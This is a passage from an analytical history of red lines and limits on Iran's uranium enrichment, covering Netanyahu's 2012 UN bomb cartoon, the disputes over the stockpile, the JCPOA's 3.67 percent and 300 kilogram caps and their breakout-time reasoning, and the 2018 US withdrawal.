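The Obama administration did not dispute that Fordow was harder for Israel to hit, but argued that the United States would still be able to strike later, that sanctions needed time, and that an early attack might persuade Iran to build the bomb. Many participants at a meeting in Tel Aviv in September 2012 shared the last fear, according to *Iran Nuclear Standoff* (2012), a report by Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists that works on disarmament. They expected a strike to cause only minor delays and harden Iran's resolve, while others thought the following 50 days or so would be critical for an Israeli decision. Israelis were divided too. Dagan, who had spent eight years trying to hold the programme back, said after his retirement in 2011 that bombing Iran was the stupidest idea he had ever heard.

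Lebovic points out a weakness in Barak's argument, which is that a state that sets its limit by what it can still destroy has to know where everything is. The objection has some force, because Israeli intelligence officers had said that they did not know. Israel had a similar complaint about the American position. In August 2012 Jay Carney, the White House spokesman, said that the United States had "visibility into the program" and would know if Iran made a dash for a weapon. Asculai replied that this assumed infallible intelligence and inspectors able to sound the alarm in time, and that the stakes were too high for Israel to rely on either. Past experience supported both governments, since Iran had built Natanz and Fordow in secret, but outsiders had discovered both before they enriched any uranium.

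## Netanyahu's line at the United Nations, September 2012 to November 2013

By late summer 2012, Netanyahu wanted Obama to announce how far Iran could go before the United States attacked. Obama refused in an hour-long telephone call in mid-September. According to PBS NewsHour's *Netanyahu Raises With 'Red Line'; Obama Still Keeping Cards Close* (2012), Obama's advisers thought an announced line would commit the United States to military action at a time of Iran's choosing. One official said that with such a line, "you're telling the other side they can go right up to it". On 27 September, two weeks after the call, Netanyahu set out his own red line at the General Assembly in New York.

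### The drawing

In *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York*, Netanyahu (2012) held up a cartoon of a round bomb with a fuse and described three stages that Iran had to complete to fill it: producing enough low-enriched uranium, then enough "medium enriched" uranium, then enough highly enriched uranium (HEU) for a first bomb. By "medium enriched" he meant 20 percent material, which is conventionally classed as HEU. He said Iran had finished the first stage and was "70% of the way there". At its current rate, he said, it would finish the second by the next spring, or by summer at the latest, and would then need only a few months, possibly a few weeks, to make enough material for a bomb. He drew a red line near the top of the bomb, at a mark labelled 90 percent. In his spoken remarks, he placed the line "before Iran completes the second stage".

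The 70 and 90 percent marks on Netanyahu's cartoon stood for shares of the separative work needed to make weapons-grade uranium. Enriching uranium to reactor fuel takes about 70 percent of that work, and enriching it to 20 percent takes about 90 percent. Netanyahu never explained this. He mentioned 70 percent without saying what it was a percentage of, and the figure 90 appeared only on the cartoon. Weapons-grade uranium is also enriched to 90 percent, so anyone who took the marks for enrichment levels would have thought he was prepared to wait until Iran was making bomb material. That was close to the American position he was arguing against.

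Netanyahu told the delegates that his facts came from IAEA reports that anybody could read online. Those reports gave only masses of UF6, not the 70 and 90 percent figures. Arms Control Wonk still blamed the press, complaining that most reporters had described the confusion or the cartoon without trying to work out the message. In a Haaretz article republished by Harvard's Belfer Center, Graham Allison offered American football as a better analogy, with 20 percent uranium putting Iran on the ten-yard line, and wrote that Netanyahu was correct on this point.

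Netanyahu also did not specify the penalty for crossing the line. He said that enrichment plants were the only nuclear installations "that we can definitely see and credibly target", but he didn't say who would attack them or when. PBS NewsHour took him to mean that Israel would hold off until after the American election and would strike in about nine months if the United States had not. BICOM, a British group that makes Israel's case, thought he had almost committed himself to bombing Natanz and Fordow if Iran reached the line, and would find it hard to back down. It also thought the speech implied that Israel would presumably not attack if Iran stopped making 20 percent uranium, shipped it abroad or turned it into reactor fuel.

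### From a drawing to a number

Predicting when Iran would reach the line required knowing how much uranium enriched to 20 percent is needed for a bomb, and the speech gave no figure. BICOM and the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Understanding the Current State of the Iranian Nuclear Challenge* (2013) both gave 225 kilograms of UF6. The latter was by the former Netanyahu adviser Dore Gold, who took the figure from an American institute. The Arms Control Association's *The November 2012 IAEA Report on Iran and Its Implications* (2012) gave a range of 220 to 250 kilograms. Netanyahu later said 250, the journalist Ron Ben Yishai had said 260, and other accounts gave figures in between, such as 240.

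About 185 kilograms of UF6 at 20 percent contains one significant quantity of U-235 (25 kilograms), but centrifuges always leave some U-235 in the tails, and a plant run for speed leaves more. The table shows what each figure implies if 25 kilograms of U-235 end up in weapons-grade uranium.

| UF6 at 20 percent | U-235 it contains | U-235 left behind | Enrichment level of the leftover uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
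| 225 kg | 30 kg | 5 kg | about 4% |
| 240 kg | 32 kg | 7 kg | about 5.5% |
| 250 kg | 34 kg | 9 kg | about 6% |
| 260 kg | 35 kg | 10 kg | about 7% |

The higher figures therefore describe a faster and more wasteful run, whose leftovers would still be richer than ordinary reactor fuel. The gap between 225 and 250 may also arise because Gold and BICOM both pair the lower figure with 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, whereas the IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kilograms of the U-235 inside it. At 90 percent enrichment, 25 kilograms of uranium contains only 22.5 kilograms of U-235, which is nine tenths of a significant quantity, and 225 is nine tenths of 250. Neither Gold nor BICOM shows a calculation, but that alone would account for the difference.

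Some analysts added to the confusion by counting only the mass of the uranium, without the fluorine. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, projected that Iran could have 155 kilograms of 20 percent uranium by July 2013. That is equivalent to about 230 kilograms of UF6, so the projection was closer to Netanyahu's 250 kilograms than it appeared.

The choice of threshold made little difference to Netanyahu's forecast. In *Netanyahu's Iran Nuclear Timeline*, Kimball, Thielmann and Davenport (2012) reconstructed the forecast from the latest IAEA data. Iran held 91.4 kilograms in August 2012 and was producing 14.8 a month, so it would have enough for a bomb in May 2013, which fits a threshold of 225 kilograms. At the same rate, Iran would reach 250 kilograms in early July and 260 later that month. Netanyahu's "next spring, at most by next summer" covers all three dates.

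### Why he drew it on uranium

Netanyahu argued for drawing the line at enriched uranium because outsiders could see the plants that made it. He compared the uranium in a bomb to gunpowder and the detonator to a fuse. Enriching the uranium, he said, takes many years and thousands of centrifuges in large plants, while Iran could make the detonator in under a year, perhaps in a few months, in a workshop the size of a classroom. He warned that nobody could count on finding that workshop or the small site where Iran would assemble the warhead. To people who trusted the intelligence agencies to notice, he replied that for more than two years the agencies had not known about the enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow.

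Gold recalls that Robert Gates, Obama's first defence secretary, had already made a similar argument, asking on television how anyone would verify that a state on the threshold of a weapon had not assembled one. By contrast, inspectors at Natanz and Fordow were already weighing the uranium enriched to 20 percent.

The plants were easier to see than to destroy, however. Netanyahu called them "still vulnerable", though his defence minister had warned over the previous year that Fordow would soon be beyond Israel's reach. Netanyahu's line applied to uranium enriched to 20 percent, which came increasingly from Fordow, the plant Israel was least able to bomb. Fordow had made about a third of Iran's 20 percent uranium by August 2012 and more than half by November 2013.

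### Objections to one bomb's worth

Arms Control Wonk was not alone in thinking that waiting for one significant quantity would be too late. Gold, who supported the line, conceded that critics put the requirement for a bomb at 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and the Critical Threats Project (2013), at the American Enterprise Institute, gave a range of 15 to 25 kilograms. If 25 kilograms require 225 kilograms of UF6, 15 require 135. Iran had 134.9 kilograms by early November 2012, six weeks after the speech, so by the lower estimate it had essentially reached the line.

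Allison accepted Netanyahu's estimate that Iran was about six months from having enough 20 percent uranium for a bomb, but found his conclusion unpersuasive. To go further, Iran would have to expel the inspectors, which would warn other countries. It would then still have to make and test a weapon, giving Israel and the United States several months to act and a good justification for attacking. He also doubted that any government would run that risk for a single bomb, since testing it would leave none for deterrence. He expected Iran to wait until it had material for half a dozen, which was at least two years away. Kimball and colleagues agreed, and thought that building and testing a usable arsenal would take Iran years.

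The two sides' estimates covered different steps. For the step to weapons-grade material alone, Ben Yishai estimated a few weeks to two months, and the Critical Threats Project four to ten weeks. The Bipartisan Policy Center thought it could shrink to eight days by the summer of 2013. Allison's several months and Kimball's years include making the weapon, which Netanyahu thought Iran could do unseen. If he was right, the shorter estimates are the relevant ones, and the response would have to come within weeks of the inspectors' expulsion. His critics could answer that the expulsion would itself be the signal and that the plants would still be there to bomb.

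They also shared the Obama administration's worry that an early strike might push Iran to build the bomb. An Arms Control Wonk post described it as especially dangerous to promise force before Iran had even tried to make weapons-grade uranium. The post quotes Jeffrey Lewis, who argued that a strike could at most pause the program, and that the Supreme Leader's own indecision was already doing so. Kimball and colleagues instead proposed that Iran stop accumulating uranium enriched to 20 percent in return for some sanctions relief.

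### The stockpile after the speech

Kimball and colleagues quickly pointed out that the forecast depended on all of Iran's 20 percent enriched uranium staying in gas form. Since 17 December 2011 Iran had been sending some of the gas, UF6, to a plant at Isfahan that converts it into uranium oxide powder for the fuel plates of the Tehran research reactor. Between May and August 2012 Iran's stock of the gas shrank slightly, although it produced another 43.8 kilograms.

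Anyone could follow both quantities in the IAEA's quarterly reports to its board, beginning with *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (30 August 2012). All figures below are in kilograms of UF6 enriched to 20 percent.

| Report | Produced since 2010 | Sent for conversion or diluted | Left as gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189 | 98 | 91 |
| November 2012 | 233 | 98 | 135 |
| February 2013 | 280 | 113 | 167 |
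| May 2013 | 324 | 142 | 182 |
| August 2013 | 373 | 186 | 186 |
| November 2013 | 410 | 214 | 196 |

The second row is from the IAEA's next report. The February production figure is in the Arms Control Association's *A First Look at the February 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* (2013). The May figures are in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2013), and the last two rows are calculated from the totals and increases the IAEA reported in November 2013.

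Iran's production hardly changed, staying between 38 and 49 kilograms per interval both before and after the speech. If Iran had converted no more gas after August 2012, it would have held about 226 kilograms in May 2013 and about 274 in August. Netanyahu's forecast was good on its own assumption, but it failed because Iran sent more of its output to Isfahan for conversion. The stock of gas grew by 44 kilograms in the first interval, then by 32, 15, 4 and 10.

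In August 2012 the IAEA listed 96.3 kilograms of this material as sent for conversion, but Iran had put only 71.25 kilograms through the process by then. The rest seems to have been gas still in cylinders attached to the plant. The 71.25 kilograms contained about 48 kilograms of uranium and had yielded 31.1 kilograms of uranium as oxide.

Iran had also installed about 2,700 centrifuges in 16 cascades at Fordow, but throughout this period it fed gas into only four of the cascades. Gold calculated that running the idle ones would halve the time Iran needed to reach the line.

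Other parts of the programme, which Netanyahu's line did not cover, grew. The main hall at Natanz held 10,414 first-generation centrifuges in November 2012 and 15,420 a year later, along with 1,008 of a faster model, the IR-2m. Iran ran none of the IR-2m machines there and slightly fewer of the older cascades than before, so the added machines were reserve capacity. Its stock of uranium gas enriched to up to 5 percent rose from about 5,300 kilograms to more than 7,100.

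### The dispute of April 2013

On 23 April 2013 Amos Yadlin, the former head of military intelligence, who now ran the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, told its annual conference that Iran had crossed the line "for all practical purposes", according to Kais's *Yadlin* in Ynet. He clarified the same day that at its current rate Iran would cross the line "in a clear manner" towards the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Yadlin*.

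The week before, Netanyahu had told the BBC in London that a bomb took 250 kilograms of 20 percent uranium and that Iran had gone "from 110 to roughly 170". On 29 April he answered Yadlin without naming him, telling his parliamentary faction that Iran had not yet crossed the line he had presented at the United Nations, "but it is approaching it systematically" (The Forward, *Benjamin Netanyahu Insists Iran Hasn't Crossed Israel's Nuclear Red Line*).

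Both men were using the same IAEA data, and Yadlin explained his calculation to journalists over lunch at a conference in New York. Of the 110 kilograms or so that Iran had sent for conversion, he said, only 30 had become reactor fuel. The other 80 were oxide powder, which Iran could turn back into gas within a week. Adding those 80 to the 170 kilograms still in gas form gives 250, Netanyahu's figure. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran crossing red line with yellowcake* (2013) adds that Iran would use its yellowcake, or natural uranium concentrate, to turn the powder back into gas. That can hardly be right, because the powder needs fluorine to become UF6 gas again, and mixing in natural uranium would dilute the enriched material.

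So Iran was far past the line if one counted all the 20 percent uranium it had ever made (280 kilograms), at the line if one counted gas and powder (250), and well short of it if one counted only gas (167). The speech did not settle which count applied. Netanyahu had spoken of completing the second stage of enrichment and of being a few weeks or months from a bomb's worth of material, but had not mentioned kilograms or chemical form. If the line was meant to limit the time Iran would need, the total should include oxide that Iran could reconvert in a week. Counting only gas was better if the line was meant to be one inspectors could check, because Iran could not enrich powder and inspectors had a good chance of seeing a reconversion at the Isfahan plants, which were under IAEA safeguards. Yadlin's argument depends heavily on his one-week estimate, and he did not show how he arrived at it.

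Netanyahu had also committed himself publicly to the line. If he had agreed that Iran had crossed it, he would have had to attack or back down in public. Yadlin had made no such commitment, and he disliked the line anyway. Israel National News quotes him as calling it "a problematic definition in itself" because Iran could build a wide nuclear infrastructure without crossing it. *Former Israeli Defense Chief Urges 'Big-for-Big' Offer to Iran* (Slavin, 2013) reports that, a week after his first remarks, Yadlin told an American audience that it was wiser not to announce such limits.

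### Did the line deter Iran?

Netanyahu had told the General Assembly that "faced with a clear red line, Iran will back down". By the spring of 2013 many people thought Iran had backed down. A Washington Post editorial, which The Jerusalem Post quoted, said Obama ought to thank Netanyahu for showing that clear red lines could create time for diplomacy. The new defence minister, Moshe Ya'alon, said that nobody could make an egg out of an omelette, meaning that Iran could not recover the uranium it had converted.

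The timing counts against the view that the speech prompted Iran to convert its uranium. Iran began the conversion nine months before the speech, and about 96 of the 111 kilograms it had sent to Isfahan by February 2013 had gone there by August 2012. In the first weeks after the speech it sent nothing more, and its stock of uranium gas grew faster than in any later interval. Israel's earlier threats may have had some influence, since Barak had been warning since 2011 that the window for an attack was closing, but in that case Iran was responding to the general danger of an attack rather than to Netanyahu's specific limit.

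The months after February 2013 offer better evidence that the line worked. Iran sent about 100 kilograms for conversion by November, and it sent most as the stock approached 200 kilograms. It also left twelve cascades at Fordow idle when it could have started them. A government that wanted to keep enriching to 20 percent without giving Israel a reason to attack would have behaved much like this. Gold, who had good reason to want the line to work, wrote that Iran had been "careful not to cross" it.

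Iran said it was making fuel for research reactors, which was partly true. But it already had several years' supply for the Tehran reactor, so the need for fuel cannot explain why it kept producing at the same rate. Fuel production might explain the conversion, because a new plant working up to full capacity would also have taken in more gas each quarter. Iran's account does not rule out that it was giving way to a threat, since a government doing so would be unlikely to admit it.

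Sanctions may also explain why Iran kept its stock of 20 percent uranium below Netanyahu's line. Netanyahu told the General Assembly that they had curbed Iran's oil exports and hit its economy hard, though they had not stopped the programme. If Iran wanted relief, it could offer to give up the 20 percent uranium in exchange. That would have been a reason to keep making it, but also to keep the stock below the level at which talks might give way to bombing. Hassan Rouhani won the June 2013 election after promising to ease Iran's isolation. His victory came too late to explain Iran's restraint the previous winter and spring, but it probably helps explain why Iran agreed in November to give the material up.

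Netanyahu's line may well have limited Iran's stock of 20 percent enriched uranium for some months. The IAEA's figures cannot show that it did, because fear of an attack, hope of a deal and a fuel programme would all have produced the same numbers. The figures do rule out the larger claim that Iran backed down, since it kept enriching to 20 percent and expanding at Natanz. Converting the material to fuel let Iran stay below the line without stopping any of this work or admitting that it was complying. BICOM had listed conversion among Iran's options for avoiding the line a few days after the speech.

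### The interim deal

On 24 November 2013 in Geneva, Iran and the six powers agreed on the Joint Plan of Action, an interim deal to hold while they negotiated a longer one. It took effect on 20 January 2014, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2014). Iran would stop enriching above 5 percent and, within six months, dilute its whole stock of 20 percent UF6 or convert it to oxide. In return, it would receive limited sanctions relief. This was close to the trade that Kimball and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. Iran carried out the deal. Iran Watch's (2014) summary of the IAEA's November 2014 report shows that Iran had not enriched above 5 percent since the deal took effect and had no 20 percent UF6 left.

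Netanyahu called the agreement a "historic mistake". Allison (2013), in *Did Obama best Bibi's red line?*, replied that Netanyahu should have welcomed it by his own measure. Netanyahu had drawn his line at about 250 kilograms, Iran had nearly 200, and the deal would reduce that to zero.

That is a fair answer as far as the drawing goes, but Netanyahu had asked for more. He had told the General Assembly that the line would give sanctions and diplomacy time to make Iran dismantle its nuclear weapons programme "altogether". The deal dismantled no plants and left Iran with more than seven tonnes of low-enriched gas. In April, Yadlin had thought a smaller stock was enough for six bombs. Enriching that gas to weapons grade takes about three times as much work as starting from 20 percent, so the deal lengthened any dash for a bomb but did not prevent one. It also let Iran comply by converting the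 20 percent gas to oxide, the powder that Yadlin had counted against Iran in the spring.

Yadlin also disliked small bargains, though for a different reason. In April he had said that the six powers were wrong to offer Iran a modest confidence-building deal and should seek a comprehensive one that exchanged sanctions relief for tough limits. He said Israel could accept some Iranian enrichment under such a deal. Netanyahu rejected that as well. But the interim deal let Iran keep enriching to 5 percent, which was the first stage on Netanyahu's drawing and below his red line.

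## The 3.67 percent and 300 kilogram limits, 2013 to 2018

Iran and the six powers took almost twenty months to turn the interim deal into the JCPOA, which they concluded in Vienna on 14 July 2015. According to the Arms Control Association's *Zero Enrichment* (2025), the United States had stopped requiring Iran to suspend enrichment before talks by 2012, and Obama's acceptance that Iran could keep some enrichment did much to make a deal possible. The negotiators still had to agree on how much enrichment to allow.

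### Working back from a year

Iran wanted its enrichment capacity to be based on the needs of its reactors. In July 2014 the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, said that Iran would eventually need 190,000 SWU a year, about nineteen times the capacity it was then using. Russia supplied the fuel for Iran's only power reactor, at Bushehr, but Iran had reasons to distrust foreign suppliers. In the 1970s it had invested a billion dollars in Eurodif, an enrichment consortium based in France, and never received any uranium. But a plant with a capacity of 190,000 SWU a year could produce a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium in about ten days. Carnegie Endowment (2014) rejected a compromise of about 100,000 centrifuges. It suggested that Iran might start with about 10,000 SWU a year, roughly what it was already using, and send the product to Russia to be made into some of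 Bushehr's fuel.

The Americans judged the limits by breakout time. Secretary of State John Kerry promised to lengthen it from "about two months" to "a minimum of a year", according to a critical Foreign Policy Research Institute essay, *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). The choice of one year was not based on physics. *Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy* (2019), by Eric Brewer, a former intelligence official, and Richard Nephew, a former member of the American negotiating team, calls a year "a reasonable but not necessarily minimum amount of time" for governments to work out a response. It adds that Washington had judged it could stop a breakout by force even when Iran needed only a few months. The longer period was meant to leave time to try other responses first.

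With the goal fixed, the negotiators could work back to limits on the stockpile, its enrichment level and the centrifuges, which together determine breakout time. Ernest Moniz, the energy secretary and a nuclear physicist, said in a statement from the Department of Energy that its laboratories had evaluated and developed technical proposals throughout the talks. The text of the agreement, which the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) reproduces, set these limits:

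- Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent.
- It would hold no more than 300 kilograms of UF6 at that level, or the equivalent in other chemical forms.
- It would enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz, all of the first-generation IR-1 type.
- It would not enrich at Fordow or keep nuclear material there.

Iran's enrichment capacity depended on the type of centrifuge as well as the number. An IR-1 supplies about one SWU a year and the more advanced IR-6 about six, so 5,060 IR-6s would have enriched uranium about six times as fast as the same number of IR-1s. Iran had nearly 20,000 centrifuges before the deal, according to *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The deal required Iran to store the surplus under IAEA monitoring and allowed it to use stored IR-1s only to replace broken ones.

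The restriction on sites made a year's warning of a breakout more useful by moving centrifuges from Fordow to Natanz, where aircraft could destroy them. The move did not itself change how long a breakout would take.

The agreement also dealt with the 2013 dispute over whether uranium oxide counted towards Netanyahu's line. The stockpile limit covered every chemical form except finished fuel that Iran could not readily turn back into gas. Iran had to make its remaining oxide of between 5 and 20 percent into fuel plates, dilute it or send it abroad. It also promised not to build or run any plant for converting plates or scrap back to UF6. If Iran needed more 20 percent oxide for the Tehran reactor and found no commercial supplier, the other parties would provide about 5 kilograms at a time, sending each new batch only after inspectors had confirmed that Iran had used the last.

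### Why 3.67 percent

No official explanation for the 3.67 percent figure seems to have been published. The agreement refers only to limits "consistent with practical needs". The closest thing to a documented reason is a remark by Nephew in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The State Of The Deal* (2019). He said that the exact cap mattered less than "the idea of the lower the level of enrichment the better", and that 3.67 percent was typical of power reactor fuel, "so it was a convenient figure".

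That explains why the cap was near the bottom of the range for reactor fuel, but not why it was 3.67 percent rather than 3.5 or 4. The agreement sets the same figure for the fuel of the Arak research reactor, which Iran was to rebuild, but the text doesn't show which figure came first. The interim deal had allowed 5 percent. In July 2019 Abbas Araghchi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister who had helped negotiate the deal, said that the Bushehr power reactor needed fuel of about 5 percent, according to WGBH's *Iran's Uranium Enrichment Breaks Nuclear Deal Limit. Here's What That Means* (2019). If so, the cap was slightly too low for Iran to fuel its own power reactor. Enriching uranium to 3.67 percent also completes less of the work needed to reach weapons grade, about 59 percent compared with about 67 percent for enriching to 5 percent.

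The 3.67 percent limit was arbitrary by the test Altman and Miller propose, since little distinguishes it from 3.8 percent. This mattered less than it would have for a threat, because both governments had agreed to the number and did not have to guess it.

### Relaxing one limit

A blog post, Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short*, offers a deliberately crude model of how the limits combine. Suppose Iran wants 25 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent and leaves tails of 1.5 percent. The feed it needs for each kilogram of product is

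$$\frac{F}{P} = \frac{p-w}{f-w} = \frac{90-1.5}{3.67-1.5} \approx 41$$

or about 1,000 kilograms in all. Iran starts with 300 kilograms and 5,000 SWU a year of capacity, and it adds two cascades of IR-1s a month. Each kilogram at 3.67 percent takes 4.7 SWU, so it makes about 90 kilograms in the first month and rather more in each month after that. It has the full 1,000 kilograms by the end of the seventh month. Raising that to 90 percent takes another 1,000 SWU, or just under two months, which makes nine months in total. Rearranging the cascades for the higher level would bring the total nearer to a year.

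If Iran could keep 1,200 kilograms and everything else stayed the same, it would already have its feed and would need only the final 1,000 SWU, which 5,000 IR-1s can supply in about two and a half months. The table applies the same method to the other limits, changing one at a time.

| Limit relaxed | Time to make the feed | Time to reach 90 percent | Total before rearranging cascades |
|---|---|---|---|
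| None | 7 months | just under 2 months | about 9 months |
| Stockpile of 1,200 kg | none | about 2.5 months | about 2.5 months |
| Capacity of 10,000 SWU a year | nearly 4 months | about 1 month | about 5 months |
| 300 kg at 20 percent | none | under 1 month | under 1 month |

The post counts the stockpile's mass as uranium, while the agreement counts it as UF6. Counted as UF6, the larger stockpile would be about 190 kilograms short of the feed needed, which would add about two months to that case. The other cases would each lengthen by less than a month. According to the post, rearranging the cascades adds up to three months. That would bring the larger-stockpile case to five or six months, with the stockpile still counted as uranium. Nephew gave the same estimate in 2019 for 1,200 kilograms and 5,000 centrifuges, adding "perhaps less".

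The quality of the centrifuges matters as much as their number. In another case, the post keeps the 300 kilograms and the original 5,000 IR-1s but assumes that Iran can install six cascades a month of machines supplying about 6 SWU each. Breakout time falls to four or five months. The agreement therefore also restricted research on new centrifuges and their manufacture. The one-year estimate was never firm, because the speed at which Iran could install machines was a guess. Brewer and Nephew acknowledge that even America's allies had different estimates during the talks.

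### An agreed line

Most of the limits ran from January 2016, when the deal took effect. The 3.67 percent and 300 kilogram caps were to last fifteen years, and the cap of 5,060 centrifuges was to last ten years. For fifteen years, Iran was to enrich uranium only at Natanz, not at Fordow, and inspectors could enter the Natanz enrichment buildings every day. If a party complained to the Security Council of significant non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

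The last rule, known as snapback, prevented Russia or China from blocking the return of sanctions, as they normally could have blocked new ones. Under Resolution 2231, the Security Council would vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, and the United States, Britain or France could restore sanctions by vetoing it. The rule would lapse in October 2025.

The JCPOA's limits differed from the red line Netanyahu drew because Iran had agreed to them in return for sanctions relief. The agreement also stated which activities were allowed, whereas a threat only implies that activity short of the limit will go unpunished. Lebovic calls this explicit permission a "green light." The IAEA did the measuring, so neither Israel nor the United States had to persuade others of its own count.

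A government that suspected a breach first took the matter to the Joint Commission, on which all the parties sat, and the Commission had fifteen days to settle it. Foreign ministers then had another fifteen days, during which either side could ask three advisers for a non-binding opinion. The Commission had five more days to consider that opinion. After that, the complaining government could stop carrying out its own commitments or go to the Security Council, where the thirty days began. Unless the parties agreed to extend it, the whole process took 65 days, which was much shorter than a year's warning but longer than the two months Iran had needed before the deal.

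Iran could also use the procedure to complain to the Commission about sanctions. The resolution recorded Iran's statement that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". But Iran had no equivalent of snapback, so its only remedy was to start exceeding the limits.

### Two years within the limits

On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had met the agreement's initial requirements, and the UN's nuclear sanctions ended, along with most of those imposed by others. Iran had sent more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, put about two thirds of its centrifuges out of use and filled the core vessel of the Arak reactor with concrete.

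Over the next two years the agency's quarterly reports never showed Iran enriching above 3.67 percent or holding more than 300 kilograms. In February 2018 the stockpile contained about 110 kilograms of uranium, a little over half of the 203 kilograms allowed.

Iran twice exceeded a separate figure, for heavy water. Heavy water allows reactors like the one originally planned for Arak to run on natural uranium, and these reactors can produce plutonium, the other material used in nuclear bombs. The agreement estimated Iran's needs at 130 tonnes and required it to offer any excess for export. In February 2016 inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes, and within days Iran had shipped 20 tonnes abroad. In November they measured 130.1 tonnes. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, told the agency's board that such situations should not recur, and by early December Iran had sent 11 tonnes to Oman.

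No government took either case through the dispute procedure. Critics objected that Iran had tested the agreement without penalty. They noted that the United States had even agreed to buy 32 tonnes of the heavy water, and that Iran still owned what it had shipped to Oman to await a buyer. Defenders answered that the quantities were trivial and that the Arak reactor no longer had a working core. There was also some doubt about whether Iran had exceeded a limit, because the text gives 130 tonnes as an estimate of Iran's needs. The uranium limits are not worded as estimates.

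During 2016 the Joint Commission agreed not to count toward the 300 kilogram limit certain low-enriched uranium in waste and process equipment that it judged Iran could not readily recover. The quantities were small, but the parties kept the decisions confidential until December. This gave opponents of the deal a reasonable complaint, because a limit is harder to trust when outsiders cannot see how the parties interpret it.

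### The case against the deal

The most serious objection was that the limits would expire, and the text of the agreement strongly supports it. The preface says that the restrictions will give way to "a gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace" towards a commercial enrichment programme. Iran could begin making parts of more advanced centrifuges after eight years and complete machines after ten. In an April 2015 radio interview, Obama acknowledged that breakout time could shrink almost to zero by years 13 to 15. *2015 Iran Nuclear Deal Revisited*, published by MEMRI, an American institute that translates and monitors Middle Eastern media, described Iran as already a "threshold state", able to make a weapon quickly once it chose to.

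One reply to the objection that the limits would expire is that other parts of the deal lasted longer. Inspectors would monitor Iran's centrifuge parts for twenty years and its uranium concentrate for twenty-five, and Iran's promise never to seek a nuclear weapon had no time limit. Brewer and Nephew think these measures mattered more than the year's warning the limits provided, because they consider a secret plant a likelier route to a bomb than enrichment at inspected sites. To supply such a plant, Iran would have had to hide both the centrifuges and the uranium. Another reply is that a later president would have the same choices as Obama and fifteen more years of information. The value of this depends on what Iran wanted, which Lebovic thinks both sides neglected in favour of technical detail. The deal postponed the problem if Iran was determined to have a bomb, but fifteen years might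 have changed its calculations if it mainly wanted trade and recognition.

Critics also held that the deal legitimised enrichment that the Security Council had forbidden. Resolution 2231 cancelled the Council's six earlier resolutions, which Iran had defied. JINSA's *Iran's Enrichment 2015 vs. Today* (2025) argues that the agreement led eventually to a "fully legitimated and industrial-scale" programme. The Arms Control Association replies that the Council had demanded a suspension of enrichment to bring Iran to negotiate and had never meant it as a permanent ban. In 2006, officials under George W. Bush had suggested that Iran might resume enrichment after answering the IAEA's questions and showing an economic case for it.

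In 2005 Iran offered a package that included a cap of 164 centrifuges, and the United States, which wanted none, rejected it. Ten years later the United States accepted 5,060. Supporters of the deal argue that holding out for zero left Iran with more centrifuges, while opponents argue that Iran gained by ignoring the Security Council.

In March 2015, during the talks, Netanyahu told the American Congress that the deal would leave Iran with a vast nuclear infrastructure and lift the restrictions in about a decade, paving its way to a bomb. He wanted the restrictions to stay until Iran changed its behaviour towards its neighbours and Israel. The following month, the White House argued that the deal closed off Iran's path to a bomb, using a cartoon bomb in the style of the one on which Netanyahu had drawn his red line at the General Assembly.

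By the measure Netanyahu had used in 2012, the White House was right. Iran would have no 20 percent gas, and the 300 kilograms it could keep held less than a third of the U-235 in a significant quantity. But Netanyahu had drawn his line to keep Iran from ever being within a few weeks of having enough material for a bomb, and Obama himself forecast that Iran could be closer than that by the end of the deal. The agreement kept Iran well short of the line for ten years or more and then allowed it to move closer.

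### The American withdrawal

President Donald Trump had campaigned against the agreement. His administration twice certified Iran's compliance to Congress in 2017, but in October he refused to do so again, arguing that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up. He cited Iran's heavy water and its testing of advanced centrifuges. According to JINSA's *Iran Nuclear Talks Scorecard* (2025), he also listed "insufficient enforcement and near total silence on Iran's missile programs" among the deal's flaws. The nuclear limits did not cover missiles, but Resolution 2231 restricted exports of missile-related items to Iran until October 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026).

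In January 2018 Trump gave the Europeans until May to repair the agreement. On 30 April Netanyahu presented documents that Israeli agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran, and said they proved that Iran had lied about its past weapons work. The documents strengthened the argument that Iran had kept the knowledge for later use, but they did not show a breach of the uranium limits. The IAEA repeated that it had no credible indication of weapons-related work after 2009.

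The United States withdrew on 8 May 2018 and began to restore its sanctions (Mairson, 2019, *The Step-by-Step Unravelling of the Iran Nuclear Deal*). Trump argued that even a fully compliant Iran could soon reach the verge of a breakout. He objected to where the limits were set and how long they would last, and did not claim that Iran had enriched above 3.67 percent or held more than 300 kilograms. He did not use the dispute procedure or snapback. He did not need Congress's consent to withdraw, because Obama had made the agreement as a political commitment and had never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty.

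The next day Amano stated that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. Iran continued to do so for another year, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Impact* (2019), before exceeding the stockpile limit in July 2019.

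## Past the agreed limits to 60 percent, 2018 to 2024

On 8 May 2019, a year to the day after the American withdrawal, President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would stop observing the 300 kilogram limit. He gave the remaining parties to the JCPOA 60 days to deliver the sanctions relief the deal had promised. If they failed, he said, Iran would also enrich above 3.67 percent.

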